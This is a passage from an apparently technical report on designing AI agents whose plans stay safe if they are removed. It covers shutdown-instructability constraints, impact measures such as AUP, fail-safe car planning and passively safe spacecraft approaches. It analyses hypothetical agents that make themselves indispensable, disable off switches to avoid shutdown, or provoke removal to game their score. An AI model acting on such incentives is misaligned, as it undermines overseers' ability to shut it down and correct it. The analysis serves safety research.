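$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P^{\pi}(\text{vigilant})=1,\quad P^{\pi}(S=0\mid\mathrm{do}(H=0))=1,\quad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]\ge 0$$

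These constraints are the three conditions for shutdown instructability, so the algorithm finds a policy that meets them whenever one exists. At the water plant, with a neutral level of 50, they rule out plan A because its removal value is 20. The AI builds plan B even if removal is almost impossible. It can't avoid the minimum by blocking removal, because the second constraint requires it to obey and the third covers what would happen if it shut down, however unlikely that is.

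The main drawback is that someone has to supply the human utility function $U$, at least well enough to say which outcomes fall below the floor. The AI also gets no credit for exceeding the floor. Suppose plan C is worth 98 if the AI stays in control and 51 if it is removed. The AI prefers plan C to plan B, even though at a 50 percent chance of removal the town would average 74.5 from plan C and 87.5 from plan B.

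The floor is much stricter if it applies at every moment. It would then also rule out plan B, which has a removal value of 5 during the changeover week, unless the AI kept the old controls connected until the new ones were ready. A good engineer would probably do that anyway, but it may cost more, and some plants may not have room for two sets of controls. If no plan meets the constraints, the algorithm has nothing to choose from. Certainty is also hard to establish for a trained network, since no number of successful test runs can prove a probability of one.

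### Scoring only the removed branch

The third repair is to score the agent only on runs in which the training program removes it. This is the takeover objective with $p$ set to 1, except that the program chooses when to remove the agent. The agent no longer gains anything by making removal impossible, because runs in which it stays don't affect its score. Plan A scores 20 and plan B scores 85.

The AI then gives too little weight to doing its job well. Suppose that under a plan D it spends most of its time writing manuals and training the staff while the pumps run badly. If this plan is worth 40 as long as the AI stays and 86 once it has gone, the AI prefers it to plan B. A town that kept its AI for ten years would get poor water throughout. Rewards before removal still count, so a late removal date reduces this problem, but it also leads the AI to give less weight to the state its successor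 inherits.

The program also has to choose the removal date. If designers averaged over the occasions when people happened to remove the AI, the AI could improve its average by provoking a removal whenever the plant was in unusually good condition. The agent in Soares and colleagues' paper did the reverse, arranging to be shut down after bad luck.

It is more practical to use the branch where the agent is removed as a second score alongside the ordinary one. If the weights on the two scores are fixed, the objective is the same as causal indifference with the outcome scored, so an agent that can refuse to leave still needs a penalty for refusing.

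### Practice against an adversary

Most agents trained with interruptions where the outcome still counts come from research on robustness. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), an adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ at each step and picks the most harmful action. The purpose was to prepare robots for sudden pushes and for bodies heavier or lighter than the ones they trained with.

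If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the best achievable value is

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b)$$

The basic algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best policy against the current adversary and switching the adversary to whichever action looks worst for the agent one step ahead. Tessler and colleagues proved that this converges to a stable solution, in which neither side can do better by changing its policy. For robots, they replaced the exact calculations with three neural networks, one for the agent, one for the adversary and one to estimate values, and updated the agent ten times for each adversary update.

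They tuned the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and tested it with body masses not used in training. The best results came with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. In most of the other simulated tasks, agents trained with $\alpha$ at 0.1 were more robust than ordinary ones and also performed better without disturbances. The exception was a pole-balancing task, possibly because the adversary knocked the pole over too often for the agent to learn. Training for takeovers could fail in the same way if they came so early and so often that the agent never learned its task.

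In another experiment, the agent acted undisturbed during training but still learned from the formula that included the adversary. Most of the benefit disappeared. This suggests that an agent should go through real interruptions in training, and that adding a term to its objective may not be enough.

Unlike an AI that has been removed, the agent in this training gets control back. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the chance that the adversary acts ten times in a row is one in ten billion, so the agent learns to recover from brief interference but not to prepare for permanent removal. An AI trained this way would keep the water plant far enough from disaster that one wrong dose would do no harm. It would still choose plan A, because it would expect to be there to correct the next dose.

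Later work has made the learning more efficient. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for small worlds that keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every value. The gap between them shows how far the current policy could be from the best one. For high accuracy, the experience the algorithm needs grows at the same rate as the minimum for ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from logarithmic factors, so preparing for brief interruptions need not take much more data. Nobody has shown the same for permanent takeovers, but they may be easier to prepare for in one respect, because a fixed successor doesn't change its behavior to exploit the agent's weaknesses.

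### Training on what a successor achieves

A few systems have learned directly from how well a successor does. *Training Transition Policies via Distribution Matching for Complex Tasks* (2021) deals with an agent that has to chain together skills it learned separately. Between two skills, a transition policy moves the agent toward the kind of state in which the next skill usually starts, and a small network decides when to switch. The network receives a positive reward if the next skill then completes its part of the task and a negative one if that skill fails. It receives the same negative reward if the agent enters a failure state before the switch, so its reward depends on the transition as well as the successor. Unlike an agent facing an unplanned removal, the network can choose when the handoff happens.

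*Beyond Correctness* (2026) applies takeovers at random moments to language models. One model writes out its reasoning on a problem. The training program cuts the text at a random point between 30 and 90 percent of the way through and gives the first part to another model to continue. The first model earns a transfer reward if the second reaches the right answer, on top of the usual reward for reaching it itself. The cut point varies so that the model learns to write reasoning that another model can continue wherever it is interrupted, instead of making it clear only just before a predictable cut.

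This is very close to the takeover objective, since it gives one score for staying and another for the removed branch. It also avoids the trap, because a model writing out a solution can't stop the program from cutting it off. But the successor inherits only a page of text, which at worst leads to a wrong answer, whereas an agent interrupted while moving a company's database leaves behind files, running processes and perhaps a locked account. There seems to be no published equivalent for language-model agents that act on systems like these, though the method would carry over fairly directly wherever a program can replay the task and check the result.

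The successor can also learn to cope with whatever state it finds. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They let the original model begin a task that the robot was not supposed to finish, then transferred control to a model trained against that task. Some of these replacements never turned on a stove when they were in control from the start, but turned it on every time they took over midway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

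To fix this, they showed the replacement many half-finished states from the forbidden task, each paired with an instruction to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. They mixed in ordinary examples of permitted tasks, because without them the robot lost all its other skills. After a takeover, the original model finished the forbidden task 99.7 percent of the time, while the replacement finished it 1.3 percent of the time and dropped nothing. The replacement still succeeded at more than 90 percent of the permitted tasks in the two groups where they tested each part of the training separately.

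The experiments used the method only on tasks where a simple scripted hold had already proved safe from the states in question. Holding still works for a robot holding a bottle in the air, but it would be wrong for one tipping a pan of hot oil. A successor that can only hold still therefore relies on the first agent to avoid states where holding still is dangerous, and the first agent in these experiments was not trained to do so.

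## Standing fallback plans in cars and spacecraft

Engineers who build automated cars and spacecraft already require plans that stay safe if the controller fails. They mostly enforce this with a separate program that checks each plan before the machine carries it out and rejects any that lacks a safe way to stop. Takeover training instead tries to teach the controller itself to prefer plans that stay safe if it fails.

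### One planning cycle in an automated car

In fail-safe motion planning, a car may follow a planned path only if it also has a verified emergency maneuver that leads from that path to safety. Pek and Althoff describe the method in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h with another car ahead in the lane to the left. The ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path for the next several seconds, assuming the other driver will do the most likely thing and stay in lane. A prediction program then works out every place the other car could legally be at each moment, including places it could reach by cutting in and braking hard. The proposed path may well cross some of those places.

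The checking program finds the last point on the path from which the car could still avoid all of those places, and plans an emergency maneuver from there. It tries braking first, then swerving into a neighboring lane or onto the shoulder if braking wouldn't be enough. If either maneuver would work, the car may drive as far as that point, with the maneuver ready to follow. The cycle then repeats with fresh sensor readings. Usually the other driver has stayed in lane, so the program finds a new emergency maneuver further along and the car never uses the old one.

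The emergency maneuver has to end in what Pek and Althoff call an invariably safe state, one from which a simple control rule can keep the car out of collisions forever. Standing still in a suitable place counts, and so does keeping a safe distance from the car in front. If that car can brake at least as hard, the safe distance is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_b^2}{2a_b}+v\,\delta$$

where $v$ and $v_b$ are the speeds of the car and the one in front, $a$ and $a_b$ are how hard each can brake, and $\delta$ is the reaction time. At 50 km/h, with braking of 4 m/s² for the car and 5 m/s² for the one in front and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the distance is about 9 meters if both cars are moving at the same speed and about 28 meters if the one in front is parked.

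Safety carries over from one cycle to the next by induction. The car starts at a standstill and stays there if the program can't verify the first path. Once moving, the car is always following a verified path that ends in an emergency maneuver. If the program verifies a new path, the car switches to it; otherwise it continues on the old one and carries out the emergency maneuver, which already allows for anything other drivers could legally do. This argument holds only if the maneuver ends in an invariably safe state, because one that merely avoided collisions for five seconds could leave the car a meter from a wall at full speed.

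The same stored maneuver protects the passengers if the computer fails. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff keep the last verified maneuver in redundant memory, so the car can carry it out even if the planning and checking hardware fails. The brakes, the steering and the basic controller that follows the path still have to work. Here the successor is a stored list of movements, and the check sets a floor under the removal value at every moment, however unlikely a failure is. Carey and Everitt's constrained algorithm would do the same if its floor applied throughout. The car's check covers only safety, so the passengers may well end up on the hard shoulder, far from their destination.

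### Test drives and false alarms

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and they put a foam dummy car in its path. The planner accelerated the car toward the dummy to about 10 m/s, and the emergency maneuver stopped it just in front. In another, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked. In the three experiments they describe in detail, the checks took 13 to 26 milliseconds.

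*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) also reports safe results with planners that ignored other traffic and planners based on machine learning. The guarantee therefore doesn't rely on understanding or trusting the planner, which matters for AI systems in general.

The test-track scenes were fairly simple, so Pek and Althoff also ran the check on recordings of a person driving through afternoon commuter traffic near Munich. On the drive with the most rejections, the program made 6,157 checks and found an emergency maneuver in 98.4 percent of them. They reviewed the other 101 cases by hand and judged 47 of the rejections justified. In 26 of these, the driver was too close to the vehicle in front, in 18 the sensor data was too uncertain, and in 3 a pedestrian had suddenly stepped into the road.

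The remaining 54 were false alarms. Of these, 33 occurred because the prediction program didn't account for right-of-way rules, 14 because of numerical failures, and 7 because a vehicle drove off the edge of the map into a parking area. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30 percent. Pek and Althoff conclude that the method isn't overly conservative. That seems fair for this route, though a recording can't be used to tell how the drivers behind would have reacted to the extra braking.

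The guarantee assumes that other people obey the traffic rules. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call this guarantee "legal safety". The car won't cause an accident, but someone who breaks the rules can still crash into it. The prediction program can drop the assumption for a driver only after that driver has broken a rule.

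### The minimal risk condition

Driving-automation standards call the end of such a maneuver the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to when a trip can't continue. The cause may be a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the automated system, or a driver who doesn't respond to a request to take over. The widely used standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. As a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains, at levels 4 and 5 the automated system has to reach this condition without relying on a human driver.

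The right way to stop depends on the situation. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, from a European glossary, describes how a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might do better to halt at once. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposal for United Nations guidance, which says the vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on but doesn't specify how it should get there.

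The Stanford commentary calls the term ambiguous. A car stopped in the fast lane of a highway meets the definition because it is stable and stopped, but a truck may still hit it. The definition also describes only where the vehicle should end up. Fail-safe motion planning checks in every cycle that the vehicle can get there from where it is now.

### Spacecraft that drift clear

A spacecraft that loses thrust can't stop and keeps drifting along its orbit, so engineers have to choose an approach path from which it would drift harmlessly. An approach to another craft is passively safe if the spacecraft would drift clear of that craft after losing thrust at any point the safety guarantee covers.

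Breger (2007), in *Control of Spacecraft in Proximity Orbits*, an MIT doctoral thesis, added this requirement to a program that looks for the approach using the least fuel. Let $x_k$ be the position and velocity of the approaching craft relative to its target at step $k$, and $u_k$ its thrust. The motion is close to linear over short distances:

$$x_{k+1}=A\,x_k+B\,u_k$$

If all thrust fails at step $T$, every later $u_k$ is zero and the craft's state at step $k$ is simply $A^{k-T}x_T$. The program minimizes the total thrust subject to

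$$\text{position}\left(A^{k-T}x_T\right)\notin\text{target}\quad\text{for all }T\in F\text{ and all }k=T+1,\dots,N+S$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps in the approach, $S$ is how long the drift must stay clear after the planned end, and $F$ is the set of steps at which a failure might happen. Breger divided an approach lasting one orbit, about 105 minutes, into 20 steps and covered failures in roughly the last quarter of it. The drift had to stay clear for another orbit. The table gives the fuel for three approaches, measured as the total change in speed the thrusters must produce.

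| Target | Fuel without the constraint | Fuel with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rotating | 1.29 mm/s | 1.91 mm/s | 48% |
| Rotating once per orbit | 55.3 mm/s | 56.4 mm/s | 2% |
| Rotating 1.5 times per orbit | 68.7 mm/s | 69.1 mm/s | 0.6% |

The 48 percent increase is only 0.62 mm/s. A conventional approach straight along the target's orbit would have used 37.7 mm/s, so the safe path still used only about a twentieth as much.

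To estimate the benefit, Breger assumed a 0.1 percent chance of failure at each step and tried many starting positions. Without the constraint, the chance of a collision was mostly between 0.5 and 1.5 percent per approach. Applying the constraint to the second half of the approach brought that chance below 0.1 percent for most starting positions. Applying it to more than the last five steps added little benefit.

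A safety check that covers only a limited time can miss a later collision. In one of Breger's examples, the craft drifted safely for a full orbit and then hit the target soon after. A stricter constraint makes the drifting craft return to the same relative position after every orbit, so under the simplified orbital model it circles near the target and never hits it. Fuel use, measured as change in velocity, was 3.1 mm/s with no safety constraint, 3.4 with the one-orbit constraint and 7.1 with the stricter one. The stricter constraint also keeps the craft close enough to try docking again without using fuel to return.

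Passive safety covers a failed computer, lost communications or dead thrusters, because the craft can coast in each case, but it doesn't cover a thruster that jams on. Recent work has extended passive safety to engines that cut out partway through a burn. In *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025), an example craft stays outside a 25-meter sphere around its target for one orbit, whatever fraction of a burn it completes. *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (2025) addresses the same problem on the orbit planned for the Gateway lunar station.

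*Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), which plans maneuvers for the CAPSTONE 02 spacecraft, tests each plan again with more realistic physics to correct for errors in the simplified model. If the drifting craft would come too close to its target, the method assumes larger errors in the burns and plans again, which keeps the craft further away.

Passive safety often becomes impossible close to the target, so *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) requires it only in the first phase of the approach it studies. In the second phase, the craft must be able to avoid the target with whatever thrusters still work. This is called active safety, and it allows many more paths but requires part of the control system to keep working. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics*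 (2016) prefers active safety because of the wider choice of paths, and requires an escape to a safe higher or lower orbit from every point on the path.

### When a safe stop can be proved

Cars and spacecraft have four advantages that make these proofs possible. Physics limits what can happen next, since a car can't jump sideways and a drifting spacecraft follows a known orbit. The dangerous period is short, at most a few seconds for the car and a few hours for the spacecraft. Engineers agree on what counts as safe. The fallback is also fixed in advance, so the program can calculate exactly what the fallback will do.

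Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how far the first of these advantages matters for agents that learn. A checking program can replace an agent's unsafe actions with those of a fail-safe controller, but only if it has a model that covers everything the real system might do that affects safety. The model can be crude as long as it errs toward caution.

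In tests on balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated quadrotor, the agents also learned better when they lost reward each time the check intervened. A penalty like this could teach an agent to choose plans that already have a fallback, but the guarantee would still come from the check.

An open-ended task usually lacks most of these advantages. Suppose an AI is moving a factory to new suppliers and is removed halfway through. No model can reliably bound how the suppliers will respond, and a bad contract may do harm for years. The managers may disagree about whether it is safer to finish the switch or go back. The AI could still prepare a fixed fallback by keeping each old contract until the factory has a signed option to extend it for 90 days. That would be sensible, but it wouldn't prove that the fallback would work, because an old supplier might go bankrupt in the meantime.

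Stopping is itself dangerous for some systems. Krasowski and colleagues list energy grids among the applications that need hard guarantees. A grid has to match supply to demand continuously, so a controller that freezes at its last settings can cause a blackout as demand changes.

In an invented example, an AI that runs a regional grid fails while demand is rising by 5 megawatts a minute. Automatic equipment at the power stations can add 50 megawatts without new instructions, enough to cover the rise for ten minutes. If the operators need twenty minutes to take over, the AI should have kept at least 100 megawatts in reserve. The reserve needed grows with the time to take over, as the car's safe distance grows with reaction time. But unlike a car that has stopped within its safe distance, a grid that has used up its reserve still has to be controlled, so any proof that it is safe must also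 cover the operators or the backup program.

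## Impact measures and plans that need constant upkeep

The emergency maneuver in an automated car works because engineers agree that a parked car is safe. For most tasks, nobody can list the safe outcomes in advance, and an impact measure is meant to work without such a list. It penalizes an agent for changing the world, or what the agent can achieve in it, more than the task requires. Designers subtract this penalty from the agent's ordinary reward, so a robot breaks a vase to save time only if the time saved is worth more than the penalty.

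The penalty doesn't require a description of human values. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue that an agent that keeps many arbitrary goals achievable will often keep the right goal achievable too, even if nobody has written it down. If so, people who take over from the agent should still be able to get most of what they want. How far this holds depends on what the penalty measures and what it uses for comparison.

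### Three penalties for moving a crate

In an example with invented numbers, a robot has to move a crate to reach a door. At the start, the robot can produce any of the room's ten possible arrangements. Pushing the crate along the wall leaves eight of them possible, while a quicker route that wedges the crate into a corner leaves only two. Either way, the robot can't restore the exact starting arrangement.

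A penalty for making the starting state unreachable is 1 in both cases, so the robot takes the quicker route. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that reflects how much the agent has made unreachable:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}}\max\left(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\right)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the baseline state used for comparison, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. The penalty is 0.2 for pushing the crate along the wall and 0.8 for wedging it in the corner.

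Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is the method Turner and colleagues propose. It replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could achieve at goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, the agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

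Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot waits. Wedging the crate in the corner lowers the value of one goal to 2, and pushing it along the wall lowers that value to 9. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the penalty is 0.2 for the corner and 0.025 for the wall. Picking up a master key that raised both values to 15 would bring a penalty of 0.25, because AUP counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalized gains too because an agent that hides to avoid being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage hiding.

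The future-task method gives a bonus for leaving the world ready for another job. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), each possible future task is to reach some state $i$, and the bonus in a world without chance events is

$$r_{\text{aux}}=\beta\,D\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(n_i,\,n'_i)}$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, $n_i$ is the number of steps it would take from the current state, and $n'_i$ is the number from the baseline state. $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter. $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ at every earlier step. If all ten arrangements are equally likely to be the next task and we ignore the small discount for time, the robot earns $0.8\beta$ for the wall and $0.2\beta$ for the corner.

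### What would have happened otherwise

All three methods need a baseline. The simplest is the starting state, but the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. In a small test world that Krakovna and colleagues set in a sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent that compares the world with that state has a reason to take the dish away before then.

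The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. An agent penalized for departing from this baseline has no reason to stop a customer from eating sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for leaving it intact. To avoid the penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

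The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized only once for saving the vase, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. However, comparing a single step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the vase is still intact at the first comparison. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the agent isn't penalized for the break.

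The agent can use inaction rollouts to catch such effects. It simulates doing nothing from the current state and from the baseline state, then compares the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as being switched off for that step, so an inaction rollout simulates removing the agent with no successor. With the stepwise baseline, the rollouts compare removing the agent now with removing it one step earlier.

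Turner and colleagues show how much this matters for an off switch. An agent will shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch next. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1, but it is 250 if the rollout continues to the shutdown.

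### Driving around a bend

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) describe a problem with the stepwise baseline they recommend. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out a more alarming possibility, that the agent might conclude taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive option.

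An example with numbers invented for this report shows how each comparison handles the bend. The passengers' prospects are worth 100 if they are safe, 99 if they are safe but the coffee has spilled, and 0 after a crash. A single step without steering causes a crash. The table gives the penalty for three things the driver might do.

| Comparison | Steers | Steers and spills coffee | Lets go of the wheel |
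|---|---|---|---|
| Letting go for this step, all changes count | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Letting go for this step, only losses count | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never having set off, only losses count | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Never having set off, and nobody drives after this step | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pulling over now, and the car pulls over after this step | 0 | 1 | 100 |

If an impact measure compares the agent's actions with letting go of the wheel and penalizes every change, the agent gets the largest penalty for driving well. It can reduce that penalty by one point by spilling the coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. If the measure penalizes only losses, the agent gets no penalty for anything it does. Rollouts don't fix either version, because every simulated future ends in the same crash.

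Comparing the drive with never having set off gives sensible penalties as long as the driver stays, but it doesn't show that the passengers' safety depends on the driver. The comparison shows this only if it also removes the driver after the current step. The penalty is then 100 whatever the driver does, so it gives the driver no incentive to drive carefully.

The last row replaces inaction with a routine that brings the car to rest at the roadside. The penalty now depends on whether the coffee spills, and it would also rise if the driver entered a stretch of road with nowhere to stop. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, though they say it is hard to define a baseline that works for any task. Following the road would penalize spilling the coffee, but it assumes a competent driver is still there. A baseline can measure whether a plan survives the AI's removal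 only if it ends in a state that needs no upkeep.

### Paying once for a permanent need

A stepwise penalty can also miss damage that the agent could still prevent. In an example from the future-tasks paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the door would stay open if the agent did nothing afterward. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty it has already received. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, as in AUP, closing the door adds to the penalty because it changes the default outcome.

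The water plant has the same problem. Suppose the penalty is based on the removal value, which is 85 with the old controls. Under plan A, which only the AI can run, the removal value falls to 20 in the first week and stays there. Under plan B, it is 85 except in the changeover week, when it is 5. The penalties below are original calculations.

| Penalty | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, only losses count | 65 | 80 |
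| Stepwise, all changes count | 65 | 160 |
| Compared with never starting, first ten weeks | 650 | 80 |
| Compared with never starting, each later week | 65 | 0 |

Both stepwise penalties favor plan A because they penalize the AI only once for making itself necessary, however long the town needs it. The version that counts all changes penalizes plan B a second time when the AI connects the new controls, because this greatly changes what would happen if the AI stopped. A penalty measured against the AI never having started applies to plan A every week until the AI restores the staff's ability to cope.

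This comparison can bring back offsetting if it counts all changes. If the AI left the staff able to provide 95, it would be penalized 10 a week for the improvement and might dismantle it before leaving. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues distinguish offsetting that repairs a side effect, such as closing the door, from offsetting that undoes the task, such as putting the vase back on the belt. They propose comparing with inaction from the beginning and using a task reward that continues for as long as the vase is intact. The agent then has a reason to close the door and no reason to put the vase back.

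### Filan's objection and Turner's reply

In a 2018 online discussion of AUP, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan objected that the method "fails ungracefully" if the agent stops following it even once. Suppose an AUP agent takes a high-impact action because a motor malfunctions or its model of the world is wrong. At the next step, its baseline is the damaged world, and it is penalized for large changes to that world, including repairs. Filan worried that AUP preserves errors, whereas comparing the world with its starting state, or with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start, gives the agent a reason to correct them.

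Filan compared this to teaching a robot to walk by copying a person. A small mistake puts the robot in a position the person was rarely in, so its next move is likely to be worse. A robot that has learned which positions are good can recover more easily.

Alex Turner, who developed AUP, replied that an agent whose model was bad enough to cause the damage shouldn't be trusted to repair it, and that it should instead do nothing, let people shut it down, and leave the cleanup to them. An agent allowed to offset its effects could keep doing and undoing things on any scale. Turner also argued that AUP makes an agent less inclined to resist shutdown after a mistake.

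Filan agreed that the agent should stop if people were already moving to shut it down, but pointed out that they might take a while to notice the problem. Many errors also don't come from a faulty model. An earthquake might disrupt the engineers who supervise the agent, or a sensible action might have an unlikely consequence, and in those cases Filan thought the agent should help put things right. When Turner suggested that the agent might recalculate its past impacts, Filan thought comparing its whole history with never having acted would probably solve the problem.

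Turner's reply is persuasive in the case of a robot that has knocked over a shelf, because nothing gets worse once the robot stops. It is much weaker for a driver on a bend or an AI running plan A. Leaving the cleanup to people works only if they can shut the agent down without causing further harm, and AUP's baseline doesn't ensure they can once a plan depends on the agent. Filan's alternative would keep penalizing that dependence, provided we also assume in the comparison that the agent stops now.

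### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The early experiments mainly tested which combinations of baseline and penalty avoid bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes on small grids, including the sushi restaurant, the vase on the belt and a crate that could get stuck in a corner. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties did well on all three with the stepwise inaction baseline. With the starting-state baseline, both penalties led the agent to take the sushi, and most versions with the inaction baseline led it to put the vase back on the belt.

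Turner and colleagues used five grids and 30 random auxiliary goals. An agent passed if it avoided the side effect, and also finished its task when it was possible to do both.

| Method | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with stepwise baseline and rollouts | None |
| AUP without rollouts | Off switch |
| AUP counting only losses | Off switch |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Off switch, blocking a moving pallet |
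| AUP with inaction baseline | Putting the vase back |
| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | Off switch, putting the vase back |
| No penalty | Off switch, wedging the crate, bumping into a person |

In a test of the version without rollouts, as few as five random goals were enough to discourage side effects, which supports the idea that seemingly unrelated goals often depend on the same things. The off-switch result for the starting-state baseline is less settled, because Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the switch alone under every penalty with that baseline. The difference may come from the strength of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues chose the strength that worked best on each grid, whereas Turner and colleagues report that the agent in their version leaves the switch alone only when $\lambda$ is above 1.

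The off-switch grid tests whether an agent accepts removal, but nothing in the grid gets worse after the agent is removed. An agent could pass all five tests and still choose plan A.

The future-task experiments added grids in which the agent collects coins and boxes block the way. The coins disappear when collected, so the agent can't finish without doing something irreversible. An agent rewarded only for reversibility lost that reward whatever it did with the boxes, so it pushed them into bad positions to save time. The future-task agent, using exact calculations, avoided this side effect on the grid with two boxes, but the exact method ran out of memory with three. A small neural network used in its place averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus. In the sushi restaurant, adding the inaction baseline reduced how often the network-based agent interfered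 from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley's complex test environment, is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns or removing red cells, but its reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. SafeLife scores side effects by, in effect, removing the agent and putting nobody in its place. It lets the world run for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, then compares the green cells with those in a world where the agent never acted.

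In SafeLife, a plan can also depend on the agent's presence. The agent freezes the eight cells around it, so a pattern may survive only while the agent stands next to it. Some levels also contain spawners that keep producing new cells. An agent could spend the whole game clearing these cells away, but fencing the spawner in with crates would keep working after the agent leaves.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), AUP agents trained on four kinds of SafeLife level for five or six million steps. Their one auxiliary goal came from a network that compressed each view of the board into a single number. The ordinary agents used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

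| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks without spawners. Near spawners, where the board changes constantly, it usually left the agent wandering without reward. AUP's results were sensitive to the strength of its penalty, and agents stopped moving when the penalty was too strong. The tests also used the levels the agents had trained on.

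These results are encouraging for side effects in general. But by their description, Turner and colleagues measured the green cells at the end of the episode and didn't separate patterns that could last from patterns the agent was holding in place. The penalty also had no rollouts, so it didn't specifically favor fences over constant clearing.

### Tests with language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that impact measures have been limited to fairly simple settings because they require the full state of the world to be observable. An agent working across a company's email, databases and suppliers can't list every state it might reach, so recent work mostly replaces the original calculations with judgments about individual actions.

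*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest descendant of AUP. Several weaker models score each action the main model is considering, along with a conservative baseline action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's. The weight on the penalty rises after a harmful action and falls after harmless ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target.

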